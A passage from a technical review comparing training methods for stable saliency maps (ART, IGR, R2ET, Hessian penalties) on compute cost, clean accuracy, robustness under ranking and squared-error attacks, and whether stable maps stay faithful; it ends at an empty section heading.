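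Memory can matter as much as time. To differentiate through a gradient, the software has to store intermediate results from both the forward and backward passes. If a batch of images needs 8 GB in ordinary training, it would need about 21 GB with the combined loss and 54 GB with ART. ART takes three times as long as the Hessian penalty but needs hardly more memory, presumably because its search steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory.

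The measurements do not include ordinary min-max training. If time were proportional to passes, training would take 11 times as long as usual with a ten-step search and eight times as long with a seven-step search. On CIFAR-10, the combined loss would then take between a third and a half as long as min-max training, and the Hessian penalty about as long. But single-step min-max training takes only two passes and would probably be faster than either penalty. Whether a penalty is faster than min-max training therefore depends on the length of the search.

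### R2ET and its fast baseline

Chen, Guo and colleagues count two extra backward passes for R2ET, one at the clean input and one at the shifted input. Training on thickness directly would take two backward passes for every point on every line, so ten perturbed inputs with ten points each would require 200 passes per example.

R2ET, like the loss of Joo and colleagues, needs the gradient at a clean input and at a nearby one. The count of three passes for R2ET leaves out differentiating through these two gradients, which brings the total to five. R2ET therefore probably takes four or five times as long as ordinary training, not three times.

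Chen, Guo and colleagues contrast their two extra passes with the 40 search steps they cite for IG-NORM. With ten points per map, 40 steps would bring IG-NORM to 821 passes. But 40 steps is at the high end of the range. ART uses three, and Singh and colleagues used seven or ten for the min-max networks they trained for comparison.

The number of epochs (passes through the training data) can affect training time more than the computation per step. For CIFAR-10, R2ET trained a finished network for at most ten more epochs. At five network passes per step, that equals up to 50 epochs of ordinary training, plus the training of the original network. Singh and colleagues list 100 epochs for ART on CIFAR-10, which equals 1,700 ordinary epochs by the same count. Most of this difference comes from R2ET's shorter training run, and ART could presumably start from a finished network too.

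The only adversarial training baseline for R2ET is Fast-AT, which replaces the long inner search with a single step. Chen, Guo and colleagues chose it because it takes about as much time as R2ET. That makes sense for comparing methods given the same training time, but it doesn't show how R2ET compares with full min-max training.

The Fast-AT baseline also has no term in its loss that rewards stable maps. It searches for the perturbation that most reduces the gaps between the top features and the rest, then trains only the classification loss at that input, so the network learns to classify such inputs correctly. On Adult, Bank, MNIST and CIFAR-10, its maps were less stable than those of a network with standard training. In Singh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, however, ten-step min-max training made maps far more stable. R2ET's lead over Fast-AT is therefore weak evidence that it would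 also beat min-max training with a full search.

### Clean accuracy with ART and IG-NORM

The table gives clean accuracy in percent as Singh and colleagues report it.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.26 | 95.66 | 99.43 | 93.91 |
| Min-max on the loss | 87.32 | 92.84 | 98.36 | 92.64 |
| IG-NORM | – | – | 97.02 | 85.29 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | – | – | 95.68 | 82.35 |
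| ART | 89.84 | 95.47 | 98.47 | 93.21 |

ART was more accurate than min-max training on all four datasets, but the difference was clear only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On Flower, the lead of 0.57 points is less than one image in a test set of 136. On SVHN, ART lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, but it also barely improved top-k intersection. On CIFAR-10, it lost 5.4 points, raising the share of misclassified images from 4.7% to 10.2%.

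IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM appear to reduce accuracy the most, by about 9 and 12 points on Flower. But Singh and colleagues copied these values, like the stability scores, from the original paper.

The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the architecture. In the bird experiment, where ART searched within a smaller range of 2/255 per pixel, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 81.12% to 77.51%, while min-max training lowered it to 70.3%. With VGG, an older convolutional design, ART raised accuracy from 72.94% to 74.51%.

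Min-max training protected predictions better than ART, with higher adversarial accuracy on all four datasets and the largest gap on Flower (69.85% to 33.08%). When Singh and colleagues added the classification loss to ART's search on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy rose above that of min-max training, but clean accuracy fell from 89.84% to 85.33%, below min-max training's 87.32%. ART's advantage in clean accuracy therefore seems to depend partly on protecting predictions less.

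A method that trains without an inner search can also lose clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 83.1% on CIFAR-10 for CURE, which penalizes the curvature of the loss to make predictions more robust. CURE's adversarial accuracy was 41.4%, compared with 37.73% for ART under the same type of attack.

### Clean accuracy with IGR

Wang and Kong kept each adversarial method's settings the same with and without IGR. The table shows clean accuracy in percent before and after they added IGR.

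| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 99.43 → 99.51 | 89.75 → 80.98 | 73.09 → 73.69 |
| TRADES | 99.40 → 99.40 | 78.82 → 80.61 | 81.33 → 81.65 |
| MART | 99.39 → 99.51 | 79.43 → 81.51 | 78.97 → 79.27 |

Clean accuracy rose in seven of the nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.1 points, and did not change in another. In the ninth, min-max training on Fashion-MNIST, it fell by 8.8 points, more than the seven gains combined. Wang and Kong conclude that IGR improves adversarial accuracy without a loss on clean images, but this does not hold for the Fashion-MNIST network trained with min-max.

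The min-max network on Fashion-MNIST started with much higher clean accuracy than TRADES or MART, and IGR lowered it to about their level. Accuracy under a 20-step attack rose only from 74.69% to 76.79%. Stable maps don't seem to require this loss of clean accuracy, since on the same dataset IGR improved the top-k intersection of TRADES slightly more than that of min-max training, while the clean accuracy of TRADES went up.

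Wang and Kong's accuracy comparison does not include a network with standard training. It therefore measures how IGR changes an adversarial method's accuracy, but not the total accuracy lost to obtain stable maps. That total includes the loss from the adversarial method itself, which was almost eight points for min-max training on CIFAR-10 in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

### When the tuning rule sets the accuracy loss

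Joo and colleagues report much smaller losses. The table gives clean accuracy in percent. ATEX, a method from Tang and colleagues (2022), trains a network on the outputs of an already trained one.

| Training | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8 | 94.0 | 79.0 |
| ATEX | 88.0 | – | – |
| ART | 86.3 | – | – |
| Hessian penalty | 86.3 | 93.3 | 78.9 |
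| Euclidean term only | 86.4 | 93.3 | 78.0 |
| Euclidean and cosine terms | 86.1 | 93.0 | 78.0 |

The combined loss lowered accuracy by exactly one point on both ResNet-18 datasets. This mostly reflects the tuning rule of Joo and colleagues, which allowed accuracy to drop by at most about one point. If they had allowed three points, they would probably have reported a larger drop and more stable maps.

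With this rule, the useful comparison is how stable each method makes the saliency maps within the same limit on accuracy loss. The comparison is still slightly uneven because the Hessian penalty reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points on ImageNet-100. A stronger penalty might have made its maps more stable while staying within the limit.

The table also doesn't show any accuracy lost by switching from ReLU to softplus, because the network with standard training uses softplus too. ATEX raised accuracy by 1.2 points, but its maps were barely more stable than those from standard training.

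Chen, Guo and colleagues also set a limit in advance, but they measure performance by AUC. They state that they report a network only if its AUC reaches a minimum value. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
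| Standard training | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Minimum for other methods | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The reported model is the training checkpoint with the most stable top features among those that passed an accuracy threshold on validation data. As with Joo and colleagues, the results therefore include only models that lost little accuracy.

Some of the reported networks nevertheless fall below the stated minimum. R2ET produced the most stable maps on ADHD, where its gain in stability was clearest, but its clean AUC was 0.717, compared with 0.766 for standard training and a minimum of 0.74. Chen, Guo and colleagues cite the result as a sign that a network can be both accurate and stable, although R2ET had the third-lowest AUC of the nine methods compared. R2ET-mm and the Hessian penalty kept AUC at about 0.76, with a top-k intersection about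 13 points lower than R2ET's.

They also apply the limit unevenly on BP. They discount the Hessian penalty's high stability score there because its AUC was only 0.658, but they attach no warning to Fast-AT's score, although its AUC was lower, at 0.641.

### Why the losses cannot be ranked across papers

The published changes in accuracy can't be compared directly, because IGR's gains are relative to adversarial training, while the changes for ART and the loss of Joo and colleagues are relative to standard training. A ranking that ignored this difference would put IGR first, because it usually raised accuracy, followed by the loss of Joo and colleagues and then ART. R2ET can't be included in that ranking, since a change in AUC doesn't convert into percentage points of accuracy.

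The amount of clean accuracy ART loses depends heavily on the setup, so a figure from a single paper can mislead. ART lost 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Singh and colleagues but only 0.5 points in those of Joo and colleagues, who used a much smaller network and limited the accuracy loss to about one point.

The clean accuracy of plain min-max training differs between papers by more than any accuracy loss described above. With the same limit of 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, it was 87.32% for Singh and colleagues, who used a WideResNet-28-10, and 73.09% for Wang and Kong, who used a ResNet-18, a gap of 14 points. Even with IGR, Wang and Kong's min-max network was far less accurate than Singh and colleagues' network without it.

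The LeNet experiment by Joo and colleagues is the closest to a fair test because it compares several methods on one network and allows each the same drop in accuracy. Training with the combined loss gave more stable saliency maps than ART in less than a tenth of the time, with accuracy only 0.2 points lower. But the experiment doesn't include min-max training on the classification loss.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training with a high learning rate produced more stable saliency maps than adversarial training, without adding any gradient passes. For some networks, the alternative to min-max training that takes the least compute may therefore be changing the learning rate rather than adding a new loss.

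## Whether the stability gains hold under other attacks and measures

Stability scores vary between papers as much as clean accuracy does. On CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues report that ART keeps 92.90% of the top pixels in place under attack, with a τ of 0.918. Wang and Kong trained their own ART network and measured 70.44% and 0.688.

### Two results for ART

Both papers attack IG maps and let each pixel change by up to 8/255, but they differ in most other respects. The lower rows of the table give top-k intersection and τ.

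| | Singh et al. | Wang and Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 |
| Attack steps | 50 | 200 |
| k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Measure the attack aims to lower | τ | Top-k intersection |
| Standard training | 40.25%, 0.492 | 46.71%, 0.166 |
| Min-max on the loss | 69.00%, 0.723 | 72.21%, 0.558 |
| ART | 92.90%, 0.918 | 70.44%, 0.688 |

The larger k should have raised ART's top-k intersection, because it raises the chance level from about 3% to 33%. But scores near rank 1,000 may lie closer together, which would make that cutoff easier to attack. τ also fell, and it doesn't depend on k.

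A longer attack could explain why τ is lower for all three kinds of training, but so could the different network. ART's lead over min-max training in τ shrank only from 0.19 to 0.13, while its 24-point lead in top-k intersection became a 2-point deficit. Among the 12 defenses that Wang and Kong tested on CIFAR-10, ART has the lowest top-k intersection but the fourth-highest τ. The attack's target may explain this pattern, since an attack aimed at the top pixels would produce it if ART preserves the overall pixel order better than it preserves which pixels are in the top k.

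A different attack can cause a drop this large. Under the targeted attack described earlier, ART's top-k intersection on Singh and colleagues' own network was nearly the same as Wang and Kong's figure, though still far higher than min-max training's.

The two ART networks may also differ in how they were trained. Wang and Kong's formula computes the alignment loss on the clean image instead of the perturbed one. This is probably a notation error, since the inner search would then have nothing to maximize. Wang and Kong also don't list the weight of the alignment loss, the softplus setting or the number of search steps.

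Running both attacks on both networks, at both values of k, would separate these explanations. Singh and colleagues varied the perturbation size from 2/255 to 12/255, and ART led at every size. Neither paper varies k or the number of attack steps for ART's maps.

Wang and Kong's results on simpler images are worse for ART. On MNIST, ART kept 30.4% of the top pixels, compared with 32.2% for standard training. On Fashion-MNIST, ART kept 31.7% and standard training kept 42.8%. However, ART had a higher τ on both datasets, by 0.05 on MNIST and 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST.

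The size of the perturbation may be one reason. On these datasets, the attack can change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. In a perfectly aligned map, that is enough to reverse the order of any two pixels whose values differ by less than 0.6. Most pixels in the stroke of a digit are bright, so the attack could easily change their order.

### Ranking attacks and squared-error attacks

An attack's objective determines which changes it finds. Suppose the clean map is $(4,3)$ and an attacker can turn it into either $(8,6)$ or $(3.4,\,3.6)$. An attacker maximizing the squared distance between maps would choose $(8,6)$, which is a distance of 5 from the clean map but preserves the order of the entries. An attacker targeting the ranking would choose $(3.4,\,3.6)$, which is a distance of 0.85 away but reverses the order.

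Like the search in AAT, a squared-error attack needs a random start, because the error's derivative is zero at the clean image. The sum of gaps between the top features and the rest usually has a nonzero derivative there.

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested their R2ET networks with the ranking attack and the squared-error attack. The table shows top-k intersection in percent under each attack, in that order. For ROCT, a set of medical images, the "features" are 512 units in the network's second-to-last layer.

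| Training | COMPAS | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP | ROCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2, 99.7 | 66.5, 68.3 | 45.5, 81.1 | 69.4, 88.9 | 71.9, 77.7 |
| Hessian penalty | 82.6, 97.7 | 77.1, 78.7 | 58.2, 83.7 | 75.0, 91.4 | 78.9, 78.0 |
| R2ET | 92.0, 99.9 | 75.0, 77.4 | 71.6, 91.3 | 71.5, 89.9 | 79.3, 70.9 |

On ADHD, the squared-error attack left 81% of the standard network's top features in place, but the ranking attack left fewer than half. Testing with only the squared-error attack would have made the standard network look fairly stable and R2ET look less useful. R2ET's lead over standard training on ADHD is 10 points under that attack and 26 under the ranking attack.

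On ROCT, the squared-error attack did more damage than the ranking attack to every network except the standard one. All four R2ET variants scored between 60.2% and 70.9% under the squared-error attack, below the 77.7% of standard training. The worse of each network's two results was 71.9% for standard training, 70.9% for full R2ET and 78.0% for the Hessian penalty. R2ET's apparent success on this dataset therefore depends on testing it with the ranking attack, which targets the same gaps that its loss widens.

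Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that squared-error attacks can't effectively change the ranking. They state that more than half of the models keep at least 90% of their top features, but only 31 of the 78 results in their table reach that level.

The R2ET paper also reports attacks on the IG maps of networks trained with R2ET on gradient maps. R2ET raised top-k intersection from 56.9% to 65.8% on ADHD and from 82.8% to 90.4% on MNIST. But on Adult, standard training scored 71.8%, while the four R2ET variants scored only 54.0% to 57.3%. The paper's claim that R2ET and its variants consistently score highest, whatever the attribution method, is wrong for IG on Adult.

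### Random and worst-case perturbations

An attack estimates how much the worst perturbation can change a map, while random noise estimates the typical change. If one perturbation in a million reorders the top features, a test with 1,000 random draws has a 0.1% chance of finding one. *SAFARI* (2022) introduces a genetic algorithm that searches for the worst case and a subset simulation method that estimates the probability of a rare change by splitting it into a chain of more common events. For example, six successive events with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a million.

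Chen, Guo and colleagues' data show that random draws reveal little about attack effort when there are many features. Average thickness under Gaussian noise predicted attack effort poorly. Using the lowest thickness among a few noisy samples instead raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.58 on COMPAS, which has 16 features, but by at most 0.04 on MNIST, ADHD and BP, which have hundreds or thousands. This weakens the evidence for local gradient alignment, since Joo and colleagues report similarity under random noise as a main result and did not test a ranking attack.

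Random noise can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up under attacks on small datasets. Kamath and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel of ImageNet photographs up or down and compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with min-max training and one with standard training. The min-max network had lower top-k intersection for gradient maps (17% versus 38%) and IG maps (19% versus 26%), but higher for DeepLIFT (56% versus 29%), which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

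Ivankay and colleagues had found the opposite for IG maps on Restricted ImageNet, where min-max training raised top-k intersection under attack from 8% to 81%. The two experiments differ in their networks, perturbations and number of classes. It is therefore unclear whether min-max training makes maps more stable than standard training on large datasets, and a loss that beats min-max training on CIFAR-10 may not beat standard training on ImageNet.

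### Weaknesses that gradient-based attacks miss

Most attacks on saliency maps follow the derivative of the map with respect to the image. Several of the training losses reduce this derivative near the training images. The resulting map can be stable throughout the allowed range of perturbations, or it can barely change close to the image and then change abruptly further away.

Suppose the gap in saliency between two features is 0.2 up to a distance of 0.05 from the image, then drops to −0.1 by a distance of 0.06 and stays there. At the image, the derivative of the gap is zero, so a gradient-based attack that starts there doesn't move. Trying a point at a distance of 0.08 would reveal that the two features have swapped order. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the network is still fragile but an attacker can no longer find the weakness by following its gradients.

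Replacing ReLU with softplus to attack a network can cause the same problem. If the softplus approximates ReLU too closely, the attack has no gradient to follow, and even a fragile network looks stable.

The most direct check is a search that uses no derivatives of the map. *GenAttack* (2018) describes such a search for attacks on predictions, and the genetic algorithm in *SAFARI* applies the idea to maps. The search starts with a population of perturbed images and measures how much each one changes the map. It keeps the images that change the map most, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats. If it finds reordered maps where a gradient-based attack with the same limit finds none, the gradients failed to reveal a weakness. If it finds nothing, the network could still be fragile, because a search without gradients is inefficient in thousands of dimensions.

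Singh and colleagues ran this kind of check on ART's predictions. Accuracy was 44.7% under a gradient-free attack, 37.58% under a 40-step gradient-based attack, and 37.18% when the gradient-based attack ran for 500 steps. Since the gradient-based attack did more damage and had nearly converged, masking probably doesn't explain ART's resistance to attacks on its predictions.

The check for gradient masking was not repeated for saliency maps, and its result doesn't carry over to them. An attack on predictions uses first derivatives of the class scores, while an attack on gradient maps uses second derivatives. A network can have informative first derivatives but second derivatives close to zero. The map attacks used by Wang and Kong and by Chen, Guo and colleagues also follow gradients, so they don't rule out masking for IGR or R2ET either.

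### Measures that tolerate small shifts

The measure can also make a map look more fragile than it is. Suppose the ten most important pixels form a vertical line, and an attack moves the line one pixel to the right. Top-10 intersection falls from 1 to 0, although a person would see nearly the same map. Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k intersection and τ penalize such shifts so heavily that random noise can look as damaging as an attack.

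Their alternative, LENS (short for "locality-sensitive"), counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within a small window around it. The window is 3 by 3 pixels for $w=1$ and 5 by 5 for $w=2$. One version checks each top pixel of the original map this way, and the other checks each top pixel of the attacked map. Both equal 1 for the shifted line. LENS-Kendall instead replaces each pixel's score with the average over its window and then computes τ.

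For standard networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues left about 40% of the top pixels in place, or more than 90% when measured with the 3 by 3 window. Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing top pixels that are not too close together, because important pixels often cluster in one small part of an image. On one Flower photograph, using spread-out pixels and a 5 by 5 window raised the top-1,000 intersection from 0.14 to 0.95.

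Chance accounts for much of this increase. The windows around 1,000 spread-out pixels contain up to 25,000 pixels, more than the 16,384 in a 128 by 128 image, the size Singh and colleagues use for Flower. Almost any map would then score close to 100%. For MNIST with $k=100$, two maps with randomly scattered top pixels would have 13% of them in the same positions, but about 68% would match with a 3 by 3 window. Real top pixels form clusters, which lowers the chance level, but 90% on LENS is still much less impressive than 90% on top-k intersection.

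The attacks also did not target LENS effectively. When Kamath and colleagues changed the attack to lower LENS directly, it became weaker, even as measured by LENS. A high score may reflect a poor attack instead of a stable map, as with the squared-error attack on ADHD.

In a survey comparing LENS with human judgment, people saw the original and perturbed maps of Flower images in random order. The reported agreement was 70.37% with LENS and 29.63% with top-k intersection. However, an answer counted for top-k intersection only if the person preferred the original map. It counted for LENS if the person saw no difference, preferred the perturbed map, or found the two maps different but both related to the image. The survey therefore shows that many people accept the perturbed map, but not that they consider it the same as the original.

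Kamath and colleagues found that, on the smaller datasets, both min-max training and IG-SUM-NORM gave more stable IG maps than standard training, whether they measured stability by top-k intersection, LENS or LENS-Kendall. They did not test ART, IGR or R2ET in this comparison.

Cosine losses also compare maps pixel by pixel, so they penalize the shifted line as heavily as top-k intersection does. Averaging each score with its neighbors before computing the cosine would allow for small shifts. Kamath and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so the bounds behind the Hessian penalties still hold. Averaging can, however, lower cosine similarity. The maps $(1.1,\,-0.9,\,1.1,\,-0.9)$ and $(0.9,\,-1.1,\,0.9,\,-1.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but averaging each neighboring pair gives $(0.1,\,0.1)$ and $(-0.1,\,-0.1)$, which have a cosine of −1.

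### Comparing inputs with similar outputs

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti and colleagues change the definition of a similar input. An attribution attack only has to preserve the predicted class, so the class score may fall a long way. A different map may then correctly reflect a different prediction. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), compares a map only with maps at inputs that have nearly the same score for the predicted class:

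$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\,\|I(x)-I(\tilde x)\|_2,\qquad |f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\quad \|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho.$$

Lower values mean more stable maps. To create the similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate generative network on about 1,500 copies of each image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10-sized image.

Kiourti and colleagues then compared attribution methods on accurate networks and on inaccurate ones trained for only one or two epochs. Under OSR, the methods ranked in the same order for both. Under an older measure based on nearby training examples, IG ranked last on the accurate CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the inaccurate one. They take OSR's consistent order as a sign that it measures the attribution method rather than the network.

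Another explanation is that the methods produce scores of different magnitudes. OSR uses Euclidean distance, so a method whose scores are ten times as large as another's will tend to look ten times less stable on any network. A network could also lower its OSR just by shrinking its gradients, as with the Euclidean penalties discussed earlier. A version of OSR based on τ or top-k intersection would be more useful for comparing R2ET, IGR and ART.

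The restriction on the output is also looser than it appears. Kiourti and colleagues set $\delta$ to 5. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 5, a drop of that size in the higher score lowers that class's predicted probability from 99% to 50%. The generator loss they print also penalizes an image whose score has not changed, but not one whose score falls by 5 or even 10. This pushes generated images away from the original's score, although the definition requires them to stay near it.

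Existing tests could easily have the attack reject any perturbed image whose class score or probability changes by more than a small amount. The remaining changes in the map would then be harder to attribute to changes in the prediction. This restriction would matter most for losses such as AAT and R2ET, which do little to keep the class score stable.

### How far down a ranking is reliable

None of these measures shows how much of a ranking is worth protecting. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to find the point beyond which the order is no longer reliable. They study attribution methods that involve random sampling, such as LIME, and run each method 50 times on the same input to get a distribution of scores for each feature. The distance between two distributions is one minus the ratio of their overlap to their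 combined area, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

A ranking is k-stable if the distance between every pair of its top k features is at least some threshold, usually 0.9, and k is the largest number for which this holds. If the scores of two features are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, the distance is

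$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 requires the means to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

If $\sigma$ is 1% of the range from the lowest to the highest score, at most 38 features can be far enough apart to meet the threshold. A CIFAR-10 map has 3,072 entries, so most neighboring positions in its ranking could not meet it. This supports the earlier concern that much of a τ-based loss would come from features with nearly equal scores. In simulations, Conti and colleagues likewise found that k fell as they added features within the same range of scores.

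Their experiments cover only tabular data, and the method needs a change before it can evaluate the losses discussed here. Gradient and IG maps are the same on every run, so features with different scores would count as perfectly separated. Even the two-feature model, whose order flips after a change of 0.1, would get the highest k. Using maps from randomly perturbed inputs instead of repeated runs would fix this but would not cover the worst case.

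Conti and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the order within the top group and requires only that each feature in it be well separated from every feature outside it. With LIME on a dataset of customer cancellations, the top six features met this requirement for about 60% of inputs, but the top four did for only about 30%. R2ET fixes k before training, so its loss may widen the gap between two nearly equal features when a clear gap already exists a few places further down the ranking.

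## When a stable map stops explaining the model

No attribution attack could change a map that assigns the same scores to every image, but such a map would usually give a user no information about the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the general point that naively minimizing sensitivity produces a constant, trivial explanation. The exception is a linear model, whose constant map is correct because the model weighs the pixels the same way in every image.

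Training changes the network, not the attribution method, so a gradient map always shows the true derivative of the class score. The map can still mislead a user, because the class score is not the same as the prediction and a pixel's derivative doesn't show how the network would respond if that pixel were missing.

### Edge maps and the insertion test

Joo and colleagues' maps collapsed when the cosine term had too much weight, highlighting edges regardless of the input. The maps stayed very similar under random noise because small changes in pixel values don't move object outlines or the image border, but their insertion scores were low.

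The insertion test checks whether the network responds to the pixels that its map ranks first. For each image, it runs as follows.

1. Compute the saliency map and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Give the network an all-black image and record the probability of the true class.
3. Restore the top 5% of the pixels to their original values and record the probability again.
4. Continue in steps of 5% until the whole image is back, which gives 21 probabilities.
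5. Average the 21 probabilities.

Suppose an image has four pixels, restored one at a time. If the map ranks the decisive pixel first, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, averaging 0.72. If it ranks that pixel third, they might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95, averaging 0.39. The test never compares two maps, so being stable doesn't raise a map's score. An edge map scores poorly if the network needs other pixels to recognize the object.

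Adversarial insertion, which takes its pixel order from an attacked image's map, needs more careful reading. A map that never changes gives the same order before and after the attack, so its score doesn't drop, and the only sign of collapse is that the score is low both times.

The tuning rule of Joo and colleagues would not reliably exclude a collapsed network either, because it favors high similarity, which a collapsed network has. The networks they picked had better insertion scores than networks with standard training, so the collapsed ones had probably lost too much accuracy to qualify. Adding a minimum insertion score to the rule would be safer.

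The score also depends on how a network handles partly black images, so it is more informative for comparing two maps of one network than for comparing two networks.

### Does a truthful map look like the image?

ART trains the gradient to resemble the image, and people tend to find such maps convincing, with some reason. Networks that resist adversarial attacks have recognizable maps, which suggests that these networks rely on features people also use. ART's gradient maps also located birds better than those of a standard network.

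However, a pixel's brightness doesn't measure its importance. Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2022) point out in *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations* that ART fails when the object is darker than the rest of the image or when bright pixels lie outside it. For a black bird against a white sky, a perfectly aligned map ranks the sky above the bird. Subtracting the average pixel value doesn't solve this. If the map shows absolute values, very dark and very bright pixels then rank high and medium gray ones rank low, whatever they depict.

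Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, offer a different explanation for why gradients show recognizable structure. A classifier's scores also define a probability density over images. If all classes are equally common, the density of image $x$ within class $y$ is proportional to $e^{f_y(x)}$, so

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x f_y(x).$$

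On this reading, the gradient map shows which pixel changes would make the network rate the image as more typical of its class. It does not necessarily show what distinguishes that class from others. Fur, for example, may be typical of both cats and dogs without helping to tell them apart.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea by training networks to bring this implicit density closer to that of real images. Their penalty, called score matching, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal plus half the squared length of the gradient. They report that a better match made gradients more structured and more explanatory, while a worse match made them less so. This is some evidence that recognizable maps can also be useful. The training also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.01% to 72.20%.

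### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradient of a class score can be almost anything. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If we add the same function $q(x)$ to every class score, it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_i+q}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+q}}=\frac{e^{q}e^{f_i}}{e^{q}\sum_j e^{f_j}}=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}=p_i.$$

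Adding the same function $q$ of the input to every class score $f_i$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each score from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla q$. Because $q$ can be any differentiable function, two networks that always make identical predictions can have completely different saliency maps.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The altered network's pre-softmax scores depend strongly on units in one corner of its last pooling layer, but its probabilities are unchanged. Heat maps based on the scores become strongly distorted, while those based on the probabilities stay the same.

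By the same algebra, a network can lower some of the training losses without changing its predictions. Suppose the gradients at two nearby inputs are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Adding $10x_1$ to every class score changes them to $(12,1)$ and $(11,2)$ and raises the cosine to 0.995. Both maps now rank feature 1 first, as would the map of any other class, even though the added term doesn't affect the prediction. The Euclidean distance between the gradients is still 1.41, so the second term in the loss of Joo and colleagues doesn't penalize the change.

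A large enough shared term would give every image nearly the same map, with high similarity and low insertion scores. The edge-map collapse has the same symptoms, but a shared term may not have caused it. If the collapsed networks did lose accuracy, something else must have changed too. Comparing the maps of different classes for the same image would help identify the cause, because a dominant shared term makes those maps nearly identical.

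The other losses differ in how much they are affected by a term added to every class score. A loss that only aligned the true class's gradient with the image could be satisfied by adding a large multiple of $\|x\|^2$ to every score. This would not satisfy ART's triplet loss, because the wrong class's gradient would also align with the image and the loss would approach 0.69. IGR compares maps of a class score, so a shared linear term can raise the cosine similarity between them. R2ET uses the gradient of a probability, which a shared term cannot affect.

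A simple remedy is to compute maps from the logarithm of the probability:

$$\nabla\log p_y=\nabla f_y-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j.$$

The probabilities sum to one, so any shared $\nabla q$ cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise recommend that tests which remove pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the class score. Joo and colleagues' insertion test does this.

Using probabilities does not remove every ambiguity. Srinivas and Fleuret note that gradients of the loss can differ widely even when the losses are nearly equal. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. Losses that align gradients at nearby inputs help because they penalize the rapid gradient changes that such a ripple causes.

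### Borrowing a teacher's map

Gali and colleagues try to keep maps both stable and focused on the object. They argue that penalties on attribution changes push first and second derivatives toward zero, which makes the maps sparse and mostly black. In a survey, all ten participants agreed that the maps from an IG-norm network did not align with the object.

Their method adds a second network, the teacher, which has already gone through min-max training. The student trains on the IG-SUM-NORM objective plus a penalty on the squared distance between its own gradient map and the teacher's:

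$$\ell(x',y)+\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\|_1+\lambda\,\|\nabla f^{\text{student}}_y-\nabla f^{\text{teacher}}_y\|^2.$$

The student starts from an already robust network. On Fashion-MNIST, starting from a min-max network raised top-k intersection from 46.1% to 72.3%, but most of that gain could come from the IG term. Starting from an IG-SUM-NORM network, which already had that term, raised the intersection only from 72.1% to 73.5%. On Flower, adding the teacher's map to ART raised top-k intersection from 79.8% to 87.0%.

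Gali and colleagues measure both properties at once by multiplying the similarity between a reference map and the clean map by the similarity between the clean and attacked maps. A constant map would do badly on the first factor. But the reference map comes from a min-max network, the same kind as the teacher, so the measure favors students that imitate the teacher. On Flower, IG-SUM-NORM's combined τ of 0.812 is also higher than its plain τ of 0.797, although multiplying by a similarity of at most one should not raise the value.

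The Flower dataset includes outlines of the flowers, which provide a more independent check. When Gali and colleagues removed the background from the maps, 98.45% of the IG-norm network's top pixels remained, compared with 100% after training with the teacher, so the original maps were hardly misaligned by this measure.

The method also depends on the teacher. With a teacher trained in the standard way, top-k intersection on Fashion-MNIST fell from 72.1% to 64.5%. Even a good match with the teacher's map doesn't show that the student uses the highlighted pixels to tell classes apart.

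### Faithfulness tests on R2ET

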